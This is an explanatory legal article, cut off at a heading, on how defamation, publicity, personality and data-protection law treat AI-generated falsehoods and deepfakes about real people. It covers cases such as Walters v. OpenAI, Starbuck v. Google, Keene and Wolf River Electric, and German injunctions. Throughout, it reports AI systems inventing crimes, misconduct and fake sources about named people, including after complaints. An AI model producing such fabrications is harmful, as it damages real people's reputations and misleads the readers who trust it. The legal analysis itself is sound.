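# Which Laws Protect Real People from Being Misrepresented by AI, and Who Is Liable

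## How does AI misrepresent real people, and what should a remedy do?

Generative AI systems sometimes produce false text about real people, or faked images, audio and video of them. For example, a search summary might attribute crimes to a man who committed none, or a video might show a professor praising a pill he has never heard of. Hardly any country has a single law for these cases, so people who want a correction, a takedown or money mostly turn to older laws, chiefly those on defamation, privacy, publicity and personality rights, and data protection. Judges and lawmakers developed these laws for newspapers, photographers, advertisers and record-keepers, not for generative AI.

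Legislatures have started to target specific online harms. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, drafts and policies on harmful online information, and counted 11 new ones in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Earlier measures relied heavily on broad bans on "false information". Newer ones increasingly name a particular harm, such as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings of a person) or sexual images published without consent. This is sensible because different wrongs need different remedies. A man whom a search engine wrongly describes as a criminal needs something different from a court than a schoolgirl whose classmates fake a nude photograph of her.

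### Four kinds of harm

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 after Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that often appears above Google's search results, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, the community near Halifax that was to host the concert, read the summary and cancelled. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that MacIsaac later learned the system had drawn on articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, and that both Google and the First Nation apologised. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. According to Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, he ended the suit on 29 July, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a false statement that a language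 model makes up and presents as fact. It can happen without anyone intending harm, which is one reason why claims like this one, or the American activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, are hard to fit into defamation law, which was designed for human speakers.

A fake can also use someone's reputation to sell a product, even if that person is not a celebrity. David Taylor-Robinson, a specialist in children's public health at the University of Liverpool, learned in August 2025 that TikTok videos showed him discussing the menopause, a subject on which he has no expertise. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced the videos to footage of a public health conference and a parliamentary committee hearing. Somebody had altered the footage so that he appeared to recommend a probiotic and point viewers to a link. The videos were digital replicas,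 meaning realistic AI imitations of a real person's face, body or voice. One clip passed 365,000 views. TikTok first told his university that it had found no violation, then limited the videos' reach, and banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September.

An intimate fake is an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image of a real person who did not consent. According to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*, a lifestyle content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY alleges that it then made an AI version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. In many cases, both the maker and the person depicted are private individuals. The U.S. Copyright Office's study of digital replicas, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), describes students who post fake explicit pictures of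 their classmates. It also cites a consumer-security website's 2023 estimate that explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people in them were women. The estimate is three years old, so the first figure may well be lower now. The tools are easy to find. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported that advertisements on Meta's platforms promoted apps that "nudify" photographs of real teenagers, and xAI's chatbot Grok has produced sexualised images of real people for its users.

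Other fakes are neither commercial nor sexual, but show a person saying or doing something they never did. During an American union's contract vote, a deepfake video showed a union leader urging members to reject a deal that he had negotiated and strongly supported. A robocall used a replica of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary election. In both cases the audience was a victim too, and a legal claim that belongs only to the person depicted does little for a voter who stayed home because of the call.

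The four overlap. If the allegations are true, the EBY video was both an intimate fake and an advertisement. A lawyer may be able to frame the same video as a commercial wrong or as an assault on dignity, and the choice changes which court hears the case, what must be proved and how much money may be awarded.

### Why copyright does not fit

Copyright, which many victims think of first, protects works such as photographs, films and sound recordings, and it belongs to whoever made the work or bought the rights. The photographer owns the copyright in a portrait, and the record label often owns the copyright in a recording, but the person in the picture usually owns nothing. Someone who pastes a woman's face into a film may infringe the film owner's copyright, but that gives the woman no claim. A face or a voice is not itself a work. In a 1988 case that the singer Bette Midler brought against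 Ford, a federal appeals court wrote, "A voice is not copyrightable." The U.S. Copyright Office likewise concludes that an AI replica of someone's image or voice alone does not infringe copyright. Copyright was irrelevant for MacIsaac because the summary copied nothing of his.

Copyright can help people who film themselves. Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) reports that a doctor found an account had taken dozens of videos from her page, used AI to give her an American accent, and used the results to sell hair products. If she made the videos, she probably owns the copyright and can demand that the copies be removed. Taylor-Robinson suffered nearly the same injury but probably cannot do this, because his replica was made from other people's footage of him.

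### Developer, deployer and user

Most AI output involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model (the EU's AI Act has a similar term, "provider"). The deployer offers the model to the public in a product, such as a search engine or a social network. The user asks the system for an output and may then publish it. These are three different parties when someone uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to write about a neighbour. OpenAI trained the models Copilot launched with, Microsoft offers the product, and the user types the request and decides what to do with the answer. With AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, Google is both developer and deployer, and the user only types a query. A Munich court has treated such a summary as Google's own content, in a preliminary ruling that Google has appealed, according to Abbas and colleagues.

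The platform that hosts a fake and the business that profits from it are often indirectly involved too. In Taylor-Robinson's case, the user was an anonymous account holder, and nobody has publicly identified the model. TikTok hosted the clips, and the links led to a supplements company, Wellness Nest, which pays affiliates for sales but told Full Fact that the accounts behind the fakes were "100% unaffiliated" with it. Taylor-Robinson could therefore name only companies that denied making the clips.

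Lawmakers have targeted the people who create harmful content more often than the platforms that host it. Of the measures that Abbas and colleagues coded up to 2025, 277 target creators and 219 target platforms, though the number aimed at platforms has grown quickly since 2019. The survey leaves out ordinary defamation and privacy law, and platforms are not the same as AI developers, so the counts are only a rough guide to who is responsible.

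### Fault, strict liability and the two main remedies

Under fault liability, a victim must prove that the defendant caused the harm and was to blame for it. The degree of blame depends on whether the defendant acted on purpose, knew the portrayal was false, ignored an obvious risk, or took less care than a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused the harm, however careful the defendant was.

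Liability can depend on how much fault the law requires. The US Copyright Office recommends that a new federal law on digital replicas impose liability only on those with actual knowledge that the material is a replica of a particular person and that the person did not authorise it. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, floated a lower threshold for companies whose tools help impostors. Its chair suggested that an AI developer could be liable if it "knew or should have known" that scammers would use its software. A company that never reads its complaints may avoid liability under the Copyright Office's standard, but probably not under the Commission's.

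AI makes fault harder to find. When a newspaper prints a lie, a court can examine what the reporter knew. A language model has no state of mind to examine, so the victim has to look for fault in how people designed and tested the system and what they did after the first complaint. If a user made the fake, the victim may also pursue a company as an accomplice. Under ordinary American tort principles, that requires proof that the company knew of the wrongful act and gave it substantial assistance.

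An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, for example to delete a video. A court can grant a preliminary injunction within days or weeks, before a full trial. Damages are money, usually to compensate for proven loss, but some statutes also allow a fixed minimum sum (statutory damages), the defendant's profits, or an extra amount as punishment. The two remedies can require different proof. German law, for example, does not require fault for an order to stop, but generally does for damages. Injunctions also work better against a video, which is one identifiable file, than against a falsehood that an AI system may repeat in different words each time.

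### Five legal interests

Defamation law protects reputation against false statements of fact that reach someone else and do damage. The four American privacy torts (civil wrongs) cover intrusion, disclosure of private facts, portrayal in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. The right of publicity, found mostly in US state law, lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. In civil-law countries such as Germany, a general personality right protects dignity, reputation, image and voice together. Data protection law, above all in the EU, gives people rights against whoever decides why and how to process their information, including rights to have it corrected or erased.

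*Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) compares the American right of publicity, which courts increasingly treat as a kind of property, with the European right to one's own image, which is part of the personality right. Karabegovic argues that against deepfakes, both serve to stop others from appropriating a person's identity, but European law protects more broadly, especially against posts on social media. The difference matters most to people whose likeness has no commercial value.

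| Harm | Closest claim in the United States | Closest claim elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A system's own false statement | Defamation | Defamation or personality right; in the EU, also data protection |
| A digital replica used to sell something | Right of publicity; appropriation | Personality right |
| An intimate fake | False light | Personality right; in the EU, also data protection |
| A fake of words or acts | Defamation; false light | Personality right; defamation |

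Even the legal claim that fits best may fail. False light, for instance, requires proof that a reasonable person would find the portrayal highly offensive and that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the claim well suited to deepfake pornography but expects it not to cover depictions that are merely untrue. Some states, including New York and Texas, do not recognise it.

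### Five tests for a remedy

Five questions help to tell a useful legal claim from a nominal one:

1. Does the claim reach whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply?
2. Can the victim prove it?
3. Does the remedy undo the harm?
4. Does it serve ordinary people as well as celebrities?
5. Does it leave lawful speech, satire and reporting alone?

Economists of accident law call the party in the first question the cheapest cost avoider. In MacIsaac's case it was surely Google, since neither he nor his hosts could have stopped the system from confusing two men. The account holder could have prevented the supplement videos by not posting them, but a claim against an anonymous account is worth little. TikTok, which had received complaints, was the next best placed to act. The developer of a general tool has a harder task, because voice cloning has legitimate uses and a cloned voice sounds the same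 whether or not its owner agreed. The singer Randy Travis, for example, whose speech a stroke had limited, used generative AI to release his first song in over a decade. A developer can still ask for evidence of consent, or block its tool from making undressed images of real people at all.

Many claims will fail for lack of proof. A chatbot may give its next user a different answer, and victims often learn of a falsehood second-hand. MacIsaac had unusually good evidence because he could point to a named reader who believed the summary and to a cancelled concert. A job applicant who only suspects that an employer read something similar and never called back has no such evidence.

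The speed of a remedy matters as much as money. A sexual deepfake of Taylor Swift drew 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the account, and damages awarded years later do not undo those views. MacIsaac was worried for his safety, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), and a payment would not have made him safer. There is little good evidence on which responses work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gathers 9,705 entries on AI incidents and sorts the reported responses into types that include correction, legal action and denial. It is based on press reports and does not check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether they reduced the harm.

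A remedy should protect people who are not famous, yet some American states limit appropriation claims to people whose name or likeness has "intrinsic value", and Louisiana's digital replica statute covers only professional performers. The cost of suing excludes others, so the U.S. Copyright Office favours statutory damages or payment of the winner's legal fees, which would help victims without savings or a provable financial loss afford to sue.

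Protecting people from misrepresentation can conflict with allowing legitimate portrayals of them. Film studios use replica technology in biographical dramas, and their trade association likens it to make-up and prosthetics. New York's statute on replicas of dead performers exempts parody, satire, commentary and newsworthy works by category, whereas the Copyright Office would have courts weigh each case. Fixed categories make it easier for satirists to predict what is allowed, but case-by-case review makes it harder for fraudsters to avoid liability by labelling a replica "parody". Pressure on companies can also restrict legitimate speech without a court order. A developer that must pay for every false sentence about a person could stop its system from discussing people at all, which would shield corrupt ministers from scrutiny as well as protect others from false claims.

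## Can someone in the United States sue over a chatbot's false statement?

Yes, and several people have sued, though no leading case has yet ended in damages. OpenAI won the first case that a court decided with full reasons, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. Google has since failed to get two other cases dismissed, in Delaware in July 2026 and in Illinois that September. Both judges had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, so neither found that Google had defamed anyone.

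A person can sue for defamation under state law, so the details vary by state. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) listed five elements under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, publication to a third person, a reference to the plaintiff, the third person's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. The plaintiff must also show fault. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post, may or may not cover text that a company's own model writes. Google did not rely on it in the *Starbuck* motion.

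### How the elements fit machine-written text

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. According to the think tank AEI, the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim against Hustler magazine because the jury thought no reasonable person would believe its crude parody of him. OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also suggested that its outputs can never count as fact because they are "probabilistic". That seems wrong, because a sentence accusing a man of embezzlement makes the same accusation whether a reporter chose the words or a model predicted them. The context might still give a reader reason not to believe it, which is why the companies now rely mostly on their disclaimers.

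The plaintiff also has to show that the statement is false, which is easy when a chatbot invents a conviction and harder when it gives a slanted account of something real. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) covers two lawsuits that allege this kind of mischaracterisation rather than outright hallucination.

In libel law, "publication" means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the victim. This is easy to show for a newspaper, because courts presume that somebody read it. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and the company keeps the record. A victim who types in his own name and reads the result has reason to suspect publication but has not yet proved it. *Can AI Defame?*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, offers defendants a broader argument that generative AI merely drafts content and the user decides whether to publish it. This argument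 has some force when a user asks for a draft, but much less when someone other than the victim asks a factual question, because the answer itself communicates the statement to a third person.

The statement must refer to the plaintiff, which is complicated when a system merges two people with similar names. In 2023 a technologist called Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Haynes Boone, a law firm that has surveyed these cases, reports that the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the judge did not decide the libel questions.

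Fault is the hardest element to prove. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care over the facts than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. The defendant must have known that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but need not have acted out of spite. The plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of this, which is more than most civil claims require. Limited-purpose public figures, who count as public figures only on subjects where they have made themselves prominent, carry the same burden on those subjects.

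When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google or OpenAI writes a chatbot's sentence or reads it before the user does. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal blog founded by law professor Eugene Volokh, points out that the malice must be Google's and not its AI's. The plaintiff must therefore look to the state of mind of the people who built the system, the people who monitor its output, and whoever opened the victim's letter of complaint.

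Many states presume damage from certain grave accusations, such as accusations of serious crimes, under a rule called "defamation per se", but Tennessee never presumes it. Under the US Constitution, even a private person must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages over a matter of public concern. A private plaintiff who can prove only negligence must therefore show a real injury, which is rare when only one stranger read the falsehood in a chat window.

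### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was one of its spokesmen. After several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a summary stating that the foundation's Alan Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, the only person who received the summary, distrusted it from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

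Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss, according to Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), and the state court denied the last in January 2024. Both sides then gathered evidence. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a judgment without a trial, because the evidence left a jury nothing to decide. She gave three independent reasons.

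She held that the output had no defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as "actual facts", because he had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had seen repeated warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Riehl himself did not believe it. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, this reason alone was enough to decide the case. It is also the reason that depends most on the facts of the case, since most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger know far less than Riehl did about the subject and about chatbots.

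Walters could not prove fault either. On negligence, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done or how OpenAI fell short. His lawyer argued, as the ABA Journal reported, that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that every publisher knows it can make mistakes, and that this argument would make a company liable for any error however hard it worked to prevent them, which she called strict liability. Walters's objection to the release itself looks more like a claim of defective product design, a separate theory with its own rules. Still, her answer makes things difficult for plaintiffs. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if courts measure a company against industry practice, OpenAI more or less sets its own standard, while smaller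 developers may struggle to keep up.

Cason also found that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. By his own account, his programme draws 1.2 million listeners every 15 minutes. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. This was not enough, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described its efforts against hallucination as "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to contradict him.

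The plaintiff conceded under questioning before trial that he had suffered no damage, which defeated any presumption of harm. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Both presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice, which he could not show.

Goldman, a law professor, doubts that much follows from a ruling on so weak a claim. He thought Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had lost nothing. Haynes Boone also notes that the ruling comes from one trial court on facts that are unlikely to recur. The firm adds that Cason did not have to decide what happens if many people receive the output, if they believe it, if the victim has warned the company, or if the victim can tie the output to lost money. The three lawsuits against Google involve versions of all four situations.

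### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in Tennessee, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled four months later. He sued Google in October 2025, almost two years after first complaining to the company. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction. A Google employee wrote to him the same day. After he posted again in February 2024, she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google meanwhile merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

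The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, all of them after those notices. Nine involve invented sexual misconduct or assault. Four put him at the Capitol riot. Others gave him a criminal record, a fictitious ex-wife who accused him of stalking, and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI also made up sources for its claims. Google did not contend that any of the 22 were true. (The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard, but the Bard episode matters mainly as an early warning to Google.)

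Starbuck says that his children and colleagues received the false statements. He says that a woman asked him about assault allegations after a member of her mothers' group found them through Google AI, and that a stranger believed he had joined the riot, also because of Google AI. He alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 unique users, a figure the chatbot generated.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss tests the complaint before either side has to hand over evidence, and it is easy for a plaintiff to survive one in Delaware. The judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether recovery is "reasonably conceivable". Federal courts set a somewhat higher standard, requiring the claim to be plausible. For this motion, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. Judge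 Adams noted the assumption in a footnote and took no position on it, so her ruling is not authority on that question. Google made three arguments, on publication, actual malice and damages.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Adams replied that Delaware law requires a plaintiff to identify the recipients only in general terms. The two people who approached him met that test, though unnamed, and if millions of users had received some falsehood about him, she could infer that some of them had received one of the 22. Otherwise, she reasoned, victims of mass publication would have to describe how thousands of readers came across a libel. Google also invoked *Walters*, where the only recipient, Riehl, had not believed what he read. But Delaware does not require proof that the recipient believed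 the statement, and the Georgia court in *Walters* had ruled after hearing evidence about the warnings Riehl saw. Starbuck's complaint did not mention disclaimers, and Adams refused to assume what they said or who had seen them.

The judge held that a plaintiff must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence but may allege it in general terms at the start. She reasoned that the notices might have listed the same falsehoods and reached people at Google who could have stopped them but did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had not attached the notices to his complaint, but she observed that Google had not produced them either. She also counted the alleged invention of sources in his favour, since courts have treated a publisher's fabrications as evidence of malice.

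Finally, Google argued that Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damages and that he had not alleged any. Adams found that Tennessee courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had said he feared somebody would attack his family over the invented crimes, and that the FBI was investigating death threats against him. His claim therefore survived under either state's law, so she did not need to choose between them.

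The case is now in discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose documents and answer questions under oath. Google previewed its defence when it filed the motion, saying that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025). If the evidence shows that he or his associates typed the questions behind most of the 22 outputs, he may have trouble proving that anyone else read them. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that she would have to find the two people who approached him and question them under oath.

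### What a chatbot "admits" about itself

Two of Starbuck's most striking allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. One is the figure of 2.8 million users, and the other is that Google's AI "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google saw a contradiction in Starbuck wanting the court to trust the chatbot on these two points when his whole case is that it makes things up about him.

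Adams would not reject either allegation at this stage. She wrote that the system might count the users it has answered, or might be able to examine its own programming and have reported accurately on it. The legal standard she applied favoured this answer, because assuming that the system never produces a true statement would have been an inference in Google's favour. Both possibilities are unlikely, however, given how such systems work. A language model does not ordinarily have access to other people's conversations or to the instructions that engineers gave one another. If asked how many people it has misinformed, it will tend to give an answer of the right form, and an exact seven-digit number is what a hallucinated answer would look like. A leading question about political bias may well lead it to say that it is biased.

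The Volokh Conspiracy's post on the complaint calls these passages red herrings and expresses doubt that they are evidence of anything. Even if Google is answerable for a chatbot's sentence about Starbuck because Google published it, it doesn't follow that Google must also answer for the chatbot's sentence about Google. A false sentence can damage someone whether or not its source knew anything, but an admission is useful only if it comes from someone in a position to know. A transcript is therefore good evidence that the system produced certain words on a certain day, but not that those words are true.

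The chatbot's own account is most useful as a lead. Google presumably has some record of how often people asked its systems about Starbuck, and its engineers can testify about what they built. His lawyers can ask for both in discovery, and then they would not need to rely on the chatbot's account.

### Two stronger cases: Keene and Wolf River Electric

James Keene, whose memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, went to prison on a drug charge and won a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which reproduces much of the ruling, Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole when people searched in May and June 2025 for his net worth or whether he was still alive. One overview said the sentence was for murdering three women. The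 system had apparently confused him with Hall. Each overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements, and Keene's relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the overviews. He says he complained three times, and each time Google apologised and blamed an error by its AI.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, allowed the claim to proceed on three of the four summaries. The fourth said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth because Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. Keene had to meet the plausibility test because the case is in federal court, so his win is somewhat more significant than Starbuck's.

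Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the latest step in the case, an amended complaint filed on 14 October. Keene now alleges that the false statements continued into late September 2026, sixteen months after they began. A June 2026 summary stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, as a summary had a year earlier. Other summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene is a limited-purpose public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He seems to be seeking $250 million, although the first page of his complaint gives $2.5 million. As of mid-October, Google had not responded.

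Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the most favorable facts of any plaintiff. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some of them said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued in March 2025, and its complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even after the chief executive had assured him it was untrue. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google will certainly contest these figures.

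The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. Wolf River may need to prove only negligence and, unlike Walters, it has readers who believed the statement and acted on it. So far the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline for moving it. The judge did not address whether the statements were libellous.

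### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Google argued in Keene's case that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported. The argument is a natural one after *Walters*, which OpenAI won partly because it tells users that ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people and makes them accept terms that repeat the warning. There is also a decent policy case for the argument. A second AEI commentary welcomed the Georgia ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot gives them.

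Durkin replied that searching Google differs from using a chatbot. Riehl had chosen to use a language model and had received repeated signs that it was failing. Someone who types a name into a search engine wants facts, may not have asked for AI, and sees a confident statement with a source attached. Google argued that the link let readers check the statement, but Durkin thought it discouraged checking because a citation suggests that somebody has already done so. He also quoted Google's description of its search engine as a way to reach "relevant and reliable information". Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no warning that AI Overviews "may include mistakes", so whether anyone saw one will have to be decided later.

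Tedone (2026) adds in *AI one year on* that as people rely more on AI, it gets harder to assume that a reasonable reader doubts it. A notice that covers every answer also doesn't help the reader decide which answer is wrong. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be false" on its front page would not gain the right to call a man a murderer on page five. If a general warning were always enough, as Goldman notes, this kind of lawsuit would be over, whatever the company knew and however many people believed the output. Courts elsewhere may not accept such a warning either. ASIS International reports that a Munich court found a disclaimer insufficient.

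Still, when a user has seen a chatbot make things up, a warning on the same screen as its answer does affect what that user can reasonably believe. Disclaimers will probably work best when people know they are using a chatbot, and worst when AI summaries appear above search results without being requested. They are an even weaker defense on the question of fault. Cason treated OpenAI's warnings as a sign of good faith, but a general warning that a system makes mistakes does not rebut evidence that the company knew about a specific mistake.

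### Does ignoring a complaint prove actual malice?

Both Starbuck and Keene say they told Google about the falsehoods, and that Google understood but the falsehoods continued. For a public figure, this is the most promising route to proving actual malice because it answers the objection that defeated Walters. A complaint tells a company that its model is wrong about a particular person, when it previously knew only that the model was sometimes wrong about somebody. Courts have long allowed juries to infer malice from a refusal to retract. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's post on Starbuck's complaint, continued publication after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough, if he can prove it.

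Google argues, among other things, that the 2025 notices went to its lawyers, who do not run Gemini. Adams would not assume that the legal department has no part in policing Gemini's outputs, but by trial Starbuck will have to connect the notices to people responsible for those outputs.

A more serious reply is that knowing about one false statement does not mean knowing about the next. In 2023 Starbuck complained about a supposed link to a white supremacist. By October 2025 he faced a false claim about an invented shooting, which no engineer could have predicted from the earlier complaint. No American court has clearly answered whether it is reckless to keep running a system that has repeatedly invented crimes about the same man, when nobody could foresee the next one. Keene needs an answer less, because he can point to the same false life sentence, in the same North Carolina town, a year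 after he first reported it.

Companies may also argue that a complaint does not prove a statement false, because people often deny things that are true. This is ordinarily a fair point, but it is hard for a company to make after apologising to the person three times, as Google allegedly did to Keene.

The last reply is that the company tried and could not fix the problem. Google contended that Starbuck should have explained how it could have corrected its AI. Adams found no rule that requires this of a plaintiff before discovery, but the point will matter later, because a company that tried to correct its system and failed was probably not reckless, at least not in the same way as one that did nothing. A developer can nearly always fix the problem by stopping its system from answering questions about the named person. Companies should not do this for every politician who objects, but it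 seems a small sacrifice when the system keeps describing a man as a murderer.

Repeating a false statement after a complaint is therefore strong evidence of actual malice, but not proof. Any proof would be in Google's records of what its staff did between one complaint and the next false statement. Private plaintiffs have an easier task because they need to show only carelessness, and most people would think it careless to ignore a specific and correct complaint. An ignored complaint also helps with the gap in Walters's evidence on negligence, since a jury can judge it without an expert on training methods. Anyone who finds such a statement would do well to save a copy, send the company the exact wording and ask for a retraction in writing, which Walters never did.

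## How do courts elsewhere treat false statements by AI?

In Germany, a person can get a court to forbid a false statement without proving that the company was careless or acted with the actual malice that American public figures must prove. Regional courts there have issued such orders against xAI over its chatbot Grok, and twice against Google over AI answers in its search engine. All three rulings are interim, and none awarded damages. Libel law in England, Canada and Australia seems even more favorable to claimants, who can win damages without proving fault, but no claim there over an AI system's own false statement seems to have reached judgment.

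### The German personality right

Most German claims of this kind rest on two sections of the Civil Code, neither of which mentions reputation. Section 823 requires anyone who deliberately or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" to pay for the damage. Since the 1950s the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, has treated a general personality right as one of these other rights, deriving it from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development. Section 1004 lets an owner demand that others stop interfering with property, and courts apply it by analogy to interference with personality. The personality right also covers a person's face and voice, with some extra rules.

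Under section 1004, someone who has spread a false statement must stop even if they were not at fault, provided that they might repeat it, which courts presume after a first violation. Damages under section 823 require at least negligence and a provable loss. Courts award money for injured feelings or standing only when the violation is serious and nothing else, such as a retraction, would make up for it. German victims are therefore much more likely to win an order stopping a false statement than to receive money for it.

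The personality right has no fixed boundaries, so a court weighs it against the speaker's freedom of expression in each case. The judges first ask how a reasonable and unbiased reader would understand the words. A statement of fact is one that evidence could show to be true or false, and the outcome for such a statement depends mostly on whether it is true. People must usually tolerate true statements that hurt them, but not false ones. Opinions get more protection and need no justification, but courts give little weight to opinions based on invented facts. When a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the speaker has to show that it is true, whereas in the United States the plaintiff usually has to show that it is false.

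### What Google's summary claimed about a Munich publisher

The fullest ruling so far is LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 by one of Munich's two regional courts. The claimants were a publishing house, which sells its titles through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete suggests the word "scam" to anyone who enters the shop's name.

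According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices. It supposedly lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money after they had paid, ignored letters, and often changed its name to make itself hard to trace. The overview also included advice not to pay and to consult a lawyer. A second search six days later produced another "Yes", this time with a claim that the company sent unexpected invoices after telephone calls. Both texts linked the publisher to firms it had no connection to, and both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

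The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews left out the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm, but Google would not sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the accusations came back. The publisher and its subsidiary asked for an interim injunction.

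### Why the court called it Google's own statement

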